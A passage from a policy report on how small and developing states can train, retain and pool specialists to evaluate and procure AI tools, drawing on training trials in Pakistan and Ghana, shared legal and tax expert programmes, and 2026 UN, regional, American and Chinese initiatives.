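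The states can cooperate by demanding the same terms, which is easier than buying the same tool because their languages and health systems differ. The World Bank suggests that governments could commit in advance to buy AI tools that meet common standards for portability and auditing, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, pooled demand from many poorer countries. Pooling demand is easier for vaccines, because a dose that works in one country generally works in the next, while a chatbot has to pass a new test in every language.

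Shareef names the Caribbean Community, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission as groups that could bargain together. This would be difficult because members' procurement laws and budget years differ, and a vendor can offer one government a discount to leave the group. Buying a single product together could also make a dozen states dependent on one company, so a joint agreement with two approved vendors would be safer. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency and DFINITY launch soverign AI pilots for governments*, reports that a UN agency and DFINITY, a Swiss-based organisation, are testing an alternative to the largest cloud companies. The pilots may fail, but a country with two possible suppliers would benefit greatly from a third.

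Funders can impose terms that a small state cannot. A foundation could require every vendor it pays to accept audits, provide data exports and publish its evaluations, and those terms would then apply in all the countries the foundation supports. UNDP has helped more than 80 countries since 2008 with procurement for projects in areas such as identity, technology and elections, and it could also offer all of them the same tested contract clauses.

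Conditions from funders can also burden the people they are supposed to help. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, argues that procurement is becoming "heavier, not smarter nor safer". A ministry with one tester will struggle if each of five donors wants its own risk assessment. Donors could agree on one form and make the vendor fill it in. They could also pay for the tester's time, since a funder's conditions usually end with the grant and the ministry must then enforce the contract alone.

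## Training officials and keeping them

Most ministries will have to teach officials they already employ how to rerun a secret test, load a vendor's data export and read a monthly error report. Of the many AI courses for officials, some teach leaders what AI can and cannot do, others teach staff to use it in their daily work, and a few train specialists to test, buy or regulate tools.

| Training | Evaluating | Adapting | Governing |
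|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness for leaders | Ask for test results from local patients before approving a tool | Decide whether a repair is worth paying for | Name the person who can suspend the tool, and back that person |
| Everyday use for staff | Notice and report advice that looks wrong | Suggest better wording or point out an outdated document | Keep confidential records out of public chatbots |
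| Specialist skill | Design a test, run it and interpret the result | Trace a fault and specify the correction | Write the terms, monitor them and act on a breach |

In the invented health ministry, a morning of training might be enough for the minister and the directors, while thousands of nurses would need a few hours of practice. Only two or three people would need the specialist training, but without them nobody could run a local test if the minister asked for one.

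### What current courses teach

The table compares six programmes. Its facts come mainly from the organisers' own accounts, in allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026), Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026), UNDP (2026) and a list of UN programmes published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Apolitical is a London-based learning network for public servants, and GSMA is the trade association of mobile phone operators.

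| Programme | Length | Participants | Subjects | Money and teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank, UNDP, Google and Apolitical, from September 2026 | Self-paced, online | Officials in the bank's African member countries who work on AI in public services or related fields | AI basics and risks, leadership, procurement with AI | Free; Google and Apolitical supply the platform and content |
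| UNESCO and ITU, Nairobi, May 2026 | Four days | 30 people from 20 countries | AI governance, ethics and public services | European Union |
| UNESCO's AI Ethics Action Cohorts | Six months | Officials from Africa and small island states | Two UNESCO assessment methods, applied to a national problem | UNESCO, with expert mentors |
| UNDP and GSMA, Cairo, February 2026 | Two days | Senior officials and regulators from Egypt, Libya, Sudan, Tanzania and Jordan | Governance frameworks, regulatory approaches, a roadmap for judging readiness | GSMA's experts teach it |
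| UNESCO and Oxford, Kenya | Online | Target of 20,000 officials by 2027 | AI and digital change in government | Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund |
| Mission Karmayogi, India | Online | More than 1.3 million officials have completed AI-related courses | A range of AI-related courses | Indian government |

Most of these programmes teach awareness of AI, and some also teach a little everyday use. The short format is common elsewhere too. *Lagos partners JSG Consulting, Kigali varsity to train civil servants on AI* (Anyanwu, 2026) reports a two-day course in October 2026 for selected civil servants in Lagos. Egypt's communications ministry and National Training Academy launched a programme for senior government leaders in June (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Launches AI Training Initiative for Senior Government Leaders*).

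Two days are enough to teach a deputy minister why a tool's score in foreign tests is weak evidence of how it will perform on local patients, and an Egyptian regulator may benefit simply from meeting a Jordanian one. But courses this short do not train officials to test tools themselves. The Joint SDG Fund quotes several people who attended the four-day course in Nairobi. They mention ethics, human oversight and other countries' experience, but not testing a tool.

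A rough syllabus for the ministry's tester shows the difference. The hours are estimates.

| Skill | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading a test report, including detection rates, false alarms and base rates | 12 |
| Judging chance and choosing a sample size | 16 |
| Writing cases and a pass mark with doctors and nurses | 16 |
| Tracing a fault to the application, the model or the data | 16 |
| Contract terms and monthly monitoring | 12 |
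| Testing one real tool under supervision | 80 |
| Total | 152 |

The training takes about 25 days at six hours a day, and a two-day course covers only the top row of the table. The ministry could save 28 hours of training by choosing someone who already knows statistics, perhaps an epidemiologist from its own disease surveillance unit.

An official could fit those 25 days into six months by training one day a week. UNESCO's cohorts last that long and give participants a mentor and a real problem from their own country, so the format would suit a tester well. But the cohorts teach UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which helps participants think through a project's possible harms, and its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a country's institutions. A tester would still need to learn how to count the emergencies a chatbot misses.

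A project in Mongolia also spread out its training, with officers from six law enforcement and intelligence agencies attending three sessions between January and June 2024 and practising each technique on human trafficking cases. UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute, has offered officials from developing countries an online course called "Public Policy Evaluation for Digital Transformation". Kumar, who teaches on the course, promotes it in *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*. Kumar argues that policymakers' lack of capacity is a separate problem from missing infrastructure, low public literacy and scarce technical talent.

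### Whether training changes what officials do

The most direct evidence comes from Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges from 118 courts into three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. Another 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. The researchers built JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws.

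The JudgeGPT course taught judges to use one tool that other people had already built and tried out. It consisted of six 90-minute evening sessions on Zoom over three weeks, nine hours in all, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked the chatbot's citations against the sources.

The JudgeGPT course greatly increased judges' use of the chatbot. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while those who had the same chatbot but only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. The JudgeGPT course also moved judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot.

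Districts where more judges had the chatbot and its course also closed more cases. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had both, Mehmood and colleagues estimate a gain of 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals did not rise.

A gain of that size is hard to believe. If it came only from the trained fifth of the judges, each would have closed about 30 percent more cases. Judges in the trial decided an average of 115 cases a month, so that would mean about 36 extra cases a month for each trained judge, who sent the chatbot roughly 22 prompts a month. The case figures cover whole districts and only one year after the training began. They also leave out the judges who had the chatbot with the general course, so they cannot show how much of any gain came from the training. The login figures are much more reliable because they come from the platform's own records and compare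 randomly assigned judges.

Testers have to learn to weigh evidence about a tool. An earlier trial in Pakistan is more relevant to that skill than the training that taught judges to use one. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) used a lottery to give about 200 officials entering senior government posts either an introduction to the statistics of cause and effect or a self-help book. Each official wrote two 1,500-word essays, one summarising the book and one applying it to the job, and later joined an online workshop with a lecture by one of the book's authors. The work counted towards their graduation from the training academy, and performance there affects postings.

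Officials who received the statistics book scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular exams on research methods and public policy, enough to move an average official ahead of about 70 to 80 percent of the comparison group. The researchers also asked the officials to choose between deworming schoolchildren and installing computer labs in one town's schools, then showed them the results of a long randomised trial in which deworming had raised later earnings. Among the officials with the statistics training, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. The others did not respond this way.

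Officials of similar rank did face that choice in practice, but the answers in the exercise weren't binding. The exercise also closely matched the lesson, because the book presents randomised trials as the best evidence and the officials then saw one. The health ministry's tester would also have to notice that a vendor's trial took place in another country. Still, the training made officials want good evidence more. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* reports that they were willing to spend around $5,000 of public money on a randomised study and became less willing to pay for simple correlations. A ministry whose leaders think this way is more likely to pay for a test of its chatbot.

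A later trial by some of the same researchers, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), measured behaviour outside an exercise. Training junior officials in the usefulness of empathy doubled their blood donations, but only when blood banks asked for their exact blood type.

In Ghana, the training concerned ordinary office work. Civil servants attend a two-week course every three to five years, and nearly all complete it because it is required for a promotion interview. Critics found the course too abstract. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017), in *Training for Productivity*, describe a planned trial for about 700 officials. Half of the courses, chosen at random, would include three new two-hour sessions in which officials identify a problem in their own division and write a plan to solve it. Some divisions would also send all their staff to a one-day course.

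Azulai, Rasul and colleagues found in *Can training improve organisational culture?* that the six hours of individual training improved organisational culture and performance 6 to 18 months later. According to the World Bank's *Evidence Based Training for Civil Servants*, trained officials handled files better and were more likely to finish team tasks. This is the best evidence that a short course can change daily work, although that work was far simpler than testing an AI tool.

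Training whole divisions together had no effect in that analysis, even though colleagues could have supported each other's ideas. Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, explain that the divisions fell back on their usual hierarchy and proposed expensive changes to the entire civil service instead of small improvements to their own work. *Innovation, voice, and hierarchy in the public sector*, which draws on 744 of the plans and 51 interviews, identifies supervisors' hostility to new ideas as the main reason officials kept quiet.

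A tester is likely to face the same hostility, because a chatbot that fails its test embarrasses the director who promised it to the minister. The ministry should therefore send the director on the short awareness course before the tester starts the long one.

Studies without a comparison group are harder to interpret. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) links a course in Brazil's Federal District to higher productivity in two government cases, but the gains might have come from a custom AI tool or more motivated staff rather than the course. It also cites an institutional report that nobody had reported any AI-related problems, which is weak reassurance unless someone was looking for them.

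### Courses that vendors supply

In an announcement on allAfrica, the African Development Bank names three courses. One introduces public servants to the basics of AI and its risks, another teaches leaders how to build trust and skills, and the third is called "Smarter Procurement with AI". The bank says Stanford University Online and Italy's SDA Bocconi School of Management developed the training.

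The programme does not appear to be a sales course, since two universities wrote it, the titles mention risks and trust, and none of them names a Google product. But no title mentions testing a tool, enforcing a contract or leaving a supplier. "Smarter Procurement with AI" appears to be about using AI to buy things, which is a different skill from buying AI. Individual lessons may cover more than their titles suggest.

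The providers have a good case. Ousmane Fall, a director at the bank, said that building an understanding of AI in government "has been neglected". A ministry with no training budget usually has to choose between a free course and none, and a government school's own course could be out of date within a year. Advice produced with a vendor's involvement can still go against the vendor's interests. Google was a partner in the Wilton Park dialogue on AI in emerging economies, and the dialogue's report advises governments to plan their exit, avoid lock-in and scrutinise the terms on which a supplier may train models on their data. It also urges them to invest in procurement officials, regulators and evaluators, and to measure improvements in services instead of the number of people trained.

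The trial in Pakistan's courts shows what a vendor can gain from training officials. JudgeGPT's researchers were not selling it, but their course roughly quadrupled its use, and judges with the chatbot became more favourable to AI in their work. A company that charges by use would earn more from such a course even if the course were entirely accurate. Officials who practise on one company's product also get used to how it works, which makes a rival's product seem harder to use.

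The Cairo course raises a different concern because GSMA, which taught it, represents mobile operators, and some of the regulators attending may oversee its members. GSMA's experts have seen how rules work in more countries than most national regulators have. But they also have an interest in light rules, so participants would have needed a second teacher to hear the argument for stricter ones.

A ministry can accept a free course and add a day of its own training. Trainees could look for reasons to reject the report in which the vendor's chatbot scored 94 percent. They could also put the same twenty questions to two companies' chatbots and compare the answers. In the afternoon they could draft the letter that ends the service, including the date by which the vendor must hand over the records. The ministry would need one evaluator for the day, at the $150 it already pays.

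### Pay

Training an official also improves that official's job prospects elsewhere. Banks and software companies will value the same certificate that leads a minister to trust the ministry's tester, and the vendor whose chatbot the tester examined may be the most eager to hire them.

There is much less evidence about which officials stay than about training courses. The trials in Ghana and Pakistan followed officials for eighteen months at most, which is too short to show whether training makes them leave sooner. They do show how low public pay can be. Newly appointed civil judges in Pakistan's Sindh province earn about $750 a month, according to Mehmood and colleagues, while a judge at the same level in Brazil earns about $7,600.

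Suppose the health ministry pays its tester $750 a month and a bank offers $2,000. Matching the bank would cost the ministry an extra $15,000 a year. In the earlier example, having someone who could test a rival chatbot lowered the vendor's maximum price from at least $900,000 a year to $420,000, so the raise could save the ministry many times what it costs.

Finance ministries still have a reason to refuse. If 300 officials on the same grade demanded the same raise, granting it would cost $4.5 million a year. A separate grade for a few technical posts limits the cost, but it can cause resentment, and every profession will want to join it. India may produce some evidence on this. Its Capacity Building Commission, which leads Mission Karmayogi, began a project with Apolitical in August 2026 that will examine, among other questions, whether governments should create specialist AI roles or train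 existing staff.

### Rotation, bonds and secondments

Many civil services move officials between posts every few years. This spreads experience and makes it harder for a vendor to cultivate a friendly official over many years, but it is inefficient for specialist work. If a tester needs six months to learn the job and moves after two years, a quarter of the posting goes to training.

Having more than one tester protects a ministry better than trying to keep a single person. Suppose each tester has a 30 percent chance of leaving in any year, for a bank or another ministry, independently of the others, and nobody replaces those who go. A ministry with one tester then has a 30 percent chance of having none after a year, while a ministry with two has a 9 percent chance. To match that with one tester, the ministry would have to cut that person's chance of leaving from 30 percent to 9 percent.

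| Testers trained | Chance that at least one remains after two years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 87% |

The second tester adds far more security than the third. The calculation assumes that testers leave for unrelated reasons, so it overstates the security if one company might hire them all.

Some governments use bonds, which require an official to stay for a set period after training or repay the cost. A bond works best when the training is expensive and the rival offer is modest. If the tester's course cost $6,000 and the bank pays $15,000 a year more, the tester can repay the bond with less than five months of the extra pay. A bond large enough to prevent this might also put off the best candidates. Bonds also do not stop the government from transferring a trained official to the passport office.

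Training abroad has the same weakness if nobody plans for the official's return. *Foreign Training of Government Officers and Public Sector Capacity in Pakistan* draws on 102 interviews, mostly with officers who had received donor-funded training abroad, and describes the government's approach as passive. Before an official leaves, the ministry could at least agree on the post they will return to and the first tool they will test.

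Fellowships and secondments bring in skill for a limited time. The UN's Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector Fellowship covers officials' course fees and related activities, but not their salaries afterwards. UNDP runs a data science fellowship for technology professionals who apply AI to development problems in UNDP's own laboratory. The health ministry could also borrow a statistician from the national statistics office for a year. The statistician would keep their grade and pension, and could train the ministry's own tester while running the first few tests. The knowledge could leave with the statistician, so the agreement should require written test procedures.

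Officials may also stay for reasons other than pay, such as being allowed to use what they know. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best and colleagues, reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Giving officers more autonomy reduced the prices they paid by 9 percent without lowering quality, and the effect was stronger where the officials monitoring them tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The experiment concerned prices, not retention, and the officers were not AI specialists. But the change required no training, and testers whose reports can sit unread for months have another reason to take a job at a bank.

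Some testers will leave anyway, but a ministry can limit the damage by keeping the secret test and the steps for running it on file. A successor with a few weeks of training can then repeat the test cheaply, though learning to write a new one for the next tool will take longer.

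## Sharing expertise between countries

A new official can rerun a test that a predecessor wrote, but each new tool needs a new test, and a country of 100,000 people may have nobody to hire who can write one. Such governments can use pooled expertise, meaning specialists whom several governments pay for and share. This suits small states because a team that can handle an AI purchase costs about the same whether it serves one country or twelve.

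### What a shared team would cost

A hypothetical team of six has two evaluators, a software engineer, a contract lawyer, a data protection specialist and a manager who knows procurement. Each person costs $90,000 a year and the office costs $60,000, for a total of $600,000. After training and administration, the team has 1,020 days a year to help countries. Each country needs help with four tools a year, at 20 days per tool. If countries share the team, each one adds $10,000 in travel costs.

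| Members | Yearly cost of the team | Cost per country | Cost per day of help | Team's time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $7,500 | 8% |
| 4 | $640,000 | $160,000 | $2,000 | 31% |
| 8 | $680,000 | $85,000 | $1,063 | 63% |
| 12 | $720,000 | $60,000 | $750 | 94% |

A country working alone could hire a smaller team, but the team would lack some skills, since a statistician who reads test reports well can rarely draft an exit clause. The country could also hire consultants for 80 days at $1,200 a day, which would cost $96,000. The shared team costs each country less than that once seven countries join.

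Sharing expertise doesn't reduce every cost. A contract clause that works in one country will often work in the next, but each country still has to test a chatbot in its own languages and needs an official who can ask the team the right question and act on the answer. Testing would add $9,000 a year at the $750 a month that the hypothetical health ministry pays its tester. The twelve-member team would also have almost no slack, so if several members wanted a review before the end of the budget year, some would have to wait.

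### Trade lawyers, contract lawyers and tax auditors

Poorer countries already share experts in other fields. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, a group of lawyers in Geneva, opened in 2001 to help developing countries in disputes at the World Trade Organization. Richer members gave at least $1 million each. Developing countries made a single payment of $50,000 to $300,000, depending on their income and share of world trade, and least developed countries can use the centre without joining. Legal advice is free up to a limit. In a dispute, the hourly fee ranges from 40 Swiss francs for a least developed country to 324 for the richest developing members, far below what a commercial firm would charge.

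The Advisory Centre on WTO Law has helped in more than sixty disputes. In 2004 it supported Bangladesh in a complaint against Indian duties on its batteries, and India withdrew the duties the following year. Bangladesh was still the only least developed country to have filed a complaint when the WTO turned 25, so a lack of affordable lawyers was evidently not the only obstacle for the others. A government also has to notice that a trade barrier is illegal, and it may hesitate to bring a case against a country that gives it aid.

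The centre mostly does work that its members lack the skills to do. It trains Geneva delegates and takes government lawyers on secondment, but its litigators stay in Geneva. This is sensible for disputes, because a small country may have only one in twenty years, and a lawyer at home would forget the procedure before the next one.

The African Legal Support Facility, which the African Development Bank set up in 2008, works mostly by paying experienced law firms to advise governments that ask for help with mining contracts, power projects or debt negotiations. It also helps governments that face lawsuits from vulture funds, which buy a poor country's unpaid debt cheaply and then sue for the full amount. The development bank and donor governments provide most of the money.

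The facility's results are hard to measure, because nobody can know what contract a government would have signed without the lawyers. The firm also takes its knowledge with it when the job ends. To limit this loss, the facility trains African lawyers and has helped to write free handbooks on subjects such as power purchase agreements. A handbook can help an official prepare for a negotiation, but it is a weak substitute for having taken part in one.

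Tax Inspectors Without Borders does the most to build skills that remain in the host country. The OECD and UNDP launched it in 2015 to help tax authorities audit multinational companies. An experienced auditor, either retired or on loan from another country's tax authority, works beside local auditors on current cases. The host authority stays in charge of every case, and the visiting auditor must follow its secrecy rules and avoid conflicts of interest. Developing countries such as India and Kenya are among those that lend auditors.

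By 2024 the programme had counted more than $2 billion in extra tax collected. The participating tax authorities supply the figures, and some of the audits would have raised money without a visiting expert. But the local auditors do the work themselves, so they have practised every step by the time the expert leaves, and the tax authority keeps the skill for as long as they stay.

A similar arrangement for AI tools would send an evaluator to work beside the health ministry's tester on the first two or three tools. This would also give the tester the 80 hours of supervised practice in the syllabus, which no short course offers. The ministry could call in a lawyer, as users of the Geneva centre do, for the rare contract that goes to court.

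### What the AI networks have done

The UN's Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building began with a call from Saudi Arabia and Kenya. By February 2026, fourteen countries had named institutions to join it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The other three are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago, the only small island state in the group.

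The centres adopted a cooperation framework, and six of them met in Dakar. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide, and the network is preparing blueprints for countries that have no centre yet. Offer sheets are an easy way to start, but they list what universities and institutes already do, so a ministry that needs a symptom checker tested by next month may not find that service on any of them.

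Most of the results members reported at the February meeting came from their own existing programmes. Saudi Arabia's centre has a 26-hour online course for women that ends with a Microsoft certificate. In its first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The reported completion rate of 89 percent must refer to women who started the course, since only 21 percent of those who registered finished. Kenya has used a version for public servants to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. India offers officials from other countries around 10,000 fully funded training places a year in nearly 400 courses, some of them on AI. These programmes spread general knowledge of AI, but a tester would need about six times as many hours of training as the Saudi course provides.

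The international network of AI safety institutes is closer to what a ministry needs, because its members test models. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country. In 2025 members jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Countries outside the network can use the published methods, but the network's members will not test a chatbot for them on request.

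Members also differ in their access to models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Kenya has much less to offer such companies in return for access. Participants at a meeting summarised in the same paper generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the safety institutes, as is more data on how tools perform in real use. Poorer countries could supply much of that data, because tools fail there in ways that tests in California don't reveal.

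Regional bodies have so far provided more plans and courses than shared specialists. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement, and they count about 13 African countries with national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The African Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Brazzaville, which opened in 2022 with UN support, focuses on training and research. In Asia, a UN centre in Incheon, South Korea, has trained officials in digital government since 2006, and Southeast Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to create a regional AI safety network. That network could become a shared testing service, but its members' resources differ widely. Singapore has its own safety institute, while some ministries in the region have no evaluators.

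### The Caribbean roadmap

The Caribbean has gone furthest in agreeing on a common AI policy for small states. UNESCO worked with the region on an AI policy roadmap in 2021 and updated it in 2024 after further consultation. The trade and economic ministers of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, endorsed it on 18 June 2026, according to the *CPA UK & UNESCO Anguilla Workshop Outcome Statement on Responsible AI* (2026). UNESCO's presentation on the plan, *Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap*, organises it around four pillars and describes tools to help governments carry it out. UNESCO's Caribbean office serves 20 countries and territories, so shared tools could save a lot of duplicated drafting.

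Days after the endorsement, members of parliament and parliamentary officials from eight territories and states in the region met with British colleagues in Anguilla. They agreed to support the roadmap as the region's main framework for cooperation on AI policy. They also want oversight bodies to examine how governments buy AI, and they encouraged each legislature to choose at least one follow-up action.

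A second regional document came from a task force convened by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. The task force published an interim report (Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2025)) and refined its recommendations after regional feedback. CARICOM's secretariat and the UN telecommunications agency supported the work, according to UWI St. Augustine, a campus of the University of the West Indies. The union launched the final report at a forum in Trinidad in July 2026, where the task force's chair, Craig Ramlal, argued for pooling: "Our markets may be small individually, but together we have the scale". Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes the union's deputy head, Nigel Cassimire, asking for training that keeps talent in the region and financing that lets pilots last.

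The two regional plans do not necessarily conflict, but an official in Dominica has to read both, and neither by itself gives that official an expert to consult when a vendor's test report arrives. If the ministers wanted the roadmap to provide that help, they could start with a list of the region's evaluators, engineers and contract lawyers, and an agreement on who pays when one government borrows another's staff.

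### What Geneva and Bridgetown decided

Two UN meetings in 2026 discussed capacity at length but committed very little money to it. Before the first, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue was the first discussion of AI that 111 of the participating countries had joined, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

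The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated agreement. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists stronger capacity and infrastructure among the summary's recurring themes. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) had gone further, asking for financing and measurable progress on commitments governments had already made. The co-chairs see capacity building as part of the work before the next session, in New York in May 2027, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue's current mandate ends with that session.

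The Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November 2026, was more relevant to a ministry with one tester. It was meant to start talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year. The proposal includes common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

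According to Gill in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. There are more high-income countries, but six teams still leave most of the roughly 25 low-income countries without one. These teams are good candidates for sharing between countries, because an attack on a hospital in one country often uses a weakness that also exists in neighboring countries.

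Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies fund regional pools of the chips that run AI models, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not give an amount or name anyone who pledged money. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

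Shared chips would help a ministry that wants to run an open-weight model on machines it trusts, but they would help less with evaluation. The hypothetical health ministry spent the $8,900 for its symptom checker test on an evaluator, doctors and nurses, and needed no chips. If the regional pools go ahead, spending even a tenth of the money on people would make the machines more useful.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier AI company's models in an emergency, and said it must be a condition of sale. A lawyer can write that condition into a contract, but someone also has to check that the switch works and that hospitals can still function after an official uses it. A team shared by several countries could run that drill in each of them.

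### American and Chinese offers

The United States and China both seek AI partnerships with developing countries, but they mostly offer technology, trade or membership. Neither has offered ministries much help with checking vendors' claims.

The main US initiative is Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is non-binding, and after its June 2026 summit it had 24 signatories, including Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. The State Department then invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The money will pay for a system that speeds shipments of chips and minerals through customs, starting in Panama's ports. The project may teach Panama's customs officers a great deal about one digital system, but it won't train health ministry staff to test AI tools. At the June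 summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

A July 2025 executive order created a separate American programme that promotes packages of American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. Buyers have to accept American suppliers and export controls, and those controls can change. Kerry argued in July 2026 that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI. A government whose services run on an American package has to plan for a similar embargo.

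China has made capacity building part of its diplomacy. It led a 2024 UN resolution on the subject and promised ten training workshops by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters there. China also published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance. Tanner and colleagues describe the organisation as China's attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI, so a government that joins adds to that structure's influence.

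At a UN summit in Geneva, a Chinese research academy called on organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. This attracted less attention than other Chinese proposals, but it is the most relevant to a ministry. Shared evaluation methods are useful to anyone, but the host of the pool can influence which risks it measures. A benchmark from a Chinese state body may test answers to political questions differently from an American one, so a ministry should read the questions before adopting either.

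A small state can accept help from both the United States and China in some areas. Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica in June 2026 and also belongs to the UN capacity network alongside China. Courses and test methods are easy to combine. An official can attend a workshop in Shanghai and another in Washington the next month, and a ministry's secret test cases work equally well on American and Chinese models.

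American and Chinese chips and data centres are harder to combine. American export rules can restrict who operates a data centre that uses advanced American chips, and American officials have long pressed partners to keep Chinese equipment out of sensitive networks. A government that has accepted a Chinese loan for its data centre may therefore be told to replace part of it as a condition of an American package. It is worth asking both sides about their restrictions before signing with either. Separate systems for separate ministries would keep both options open, but running two sets of equipment is a heavy burden for a state with four engineers.

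Both powers' offers also add to the AI meetings that small governments already struggle to staff. Danish (2026) argues in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that overlapping forums have sometimes pushed developing countries' priorities aside. A ministry that sends its only tester to four partnership meetings a year loses perhaps a month of testing, depending on travel.

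### Objections to pooling

Shared specialists can have divided loyalties. Countries in a pool may compete for the same vendor's regional office, or one may own a share in the company whose product another wants to test. The Geneva trade law centre faced a more direct conflict when Bangladesh used it to bring a complaint against India, which was a member of the centre. The centre acts for only one side in a dispute and refers the other to outside lawyers on a roster. An AI team could adopt a similar rule and keep staff from working on products in which their own government or a former employer has an interest. Donors also need scrutiny, because a team funded by a cloud company will find it hard to recommend leaving that company.

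Ministries worry more about confidential data. Health ministers don't want foreigners reading patients' records, and the law may forbid it. The team usually doesn't need these records, because it can help write invented cases, show the local tester how to run them on the ministry's own machine, and see only the error counts. When the team must see real records, the tax programme is a good model, because its visitors work inside the host's office under the host's secrecy law. Contract prices are different, because members gain by comparing them and the vendor is usually the one that wants them hidden. Each government should therefore refuse confidentiality clauses that would stop it from showing the contract to the pool.

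Joint bodies can also be slow. The Caribbean roadmap took about five years to go from its first version to the ministers' endorsement, while a vendor's offer may expire in a month. Requests for help can move faster because, unlike policies, they don't need every member's agreement. The members can settle the budget and conflict rules once a year and let any government call on the team without asking the others. Joint work on a tool could likewise begin as soon as two or three members want it, and the rest could join later.

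The hardest objection to answer is that donor money is declining. UN agencies already compete for shrinking aid, and a team that depends on a three-year grant will lose its best people in the second year, when they start looking for their next job. Members' fees are a steadier source of money, but they rise for the remaining members when others leave. In the invented pool, if four of the twelve members leave, the fee for the rest rises from $60,000 to $85,000, which may persuade others to leave too. A rule requiring two years' notice would give the remaining members time to find replacements.

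An endowment, which the Geneva centre's founders also used, would spare the team yearly appeals for money. If it can safely pay out 4 percent a year, the twelve-member team would need $18 million to cover its $720,000 budget indefinitely. Most small states could not come close to affording that, but as a one-time gift it would equal about 9 percent of the $200 million that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed to their partnership.

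## Whether to build the expertise or borrow it

Consultants, universities and shared teams can do much of the evaluation of AI tools, so a government has to decide how much to do itself. The case for employing some of its own experts depends on four premises.

1. A tool can work differently in the country that buys it than where its maker tested it, so someone has to judge it locally.
2. The judge should not depend on the seller.
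3. A government cannot buy all of this judgement, because choosing advisers and checking their advice also takes knowledge.
4. A government can afford the few people it needs.

If all four are true, a government should keep a small core of staff who can judge tools. It does not follow that the government should train models or own data centres.

### Better models and local checks

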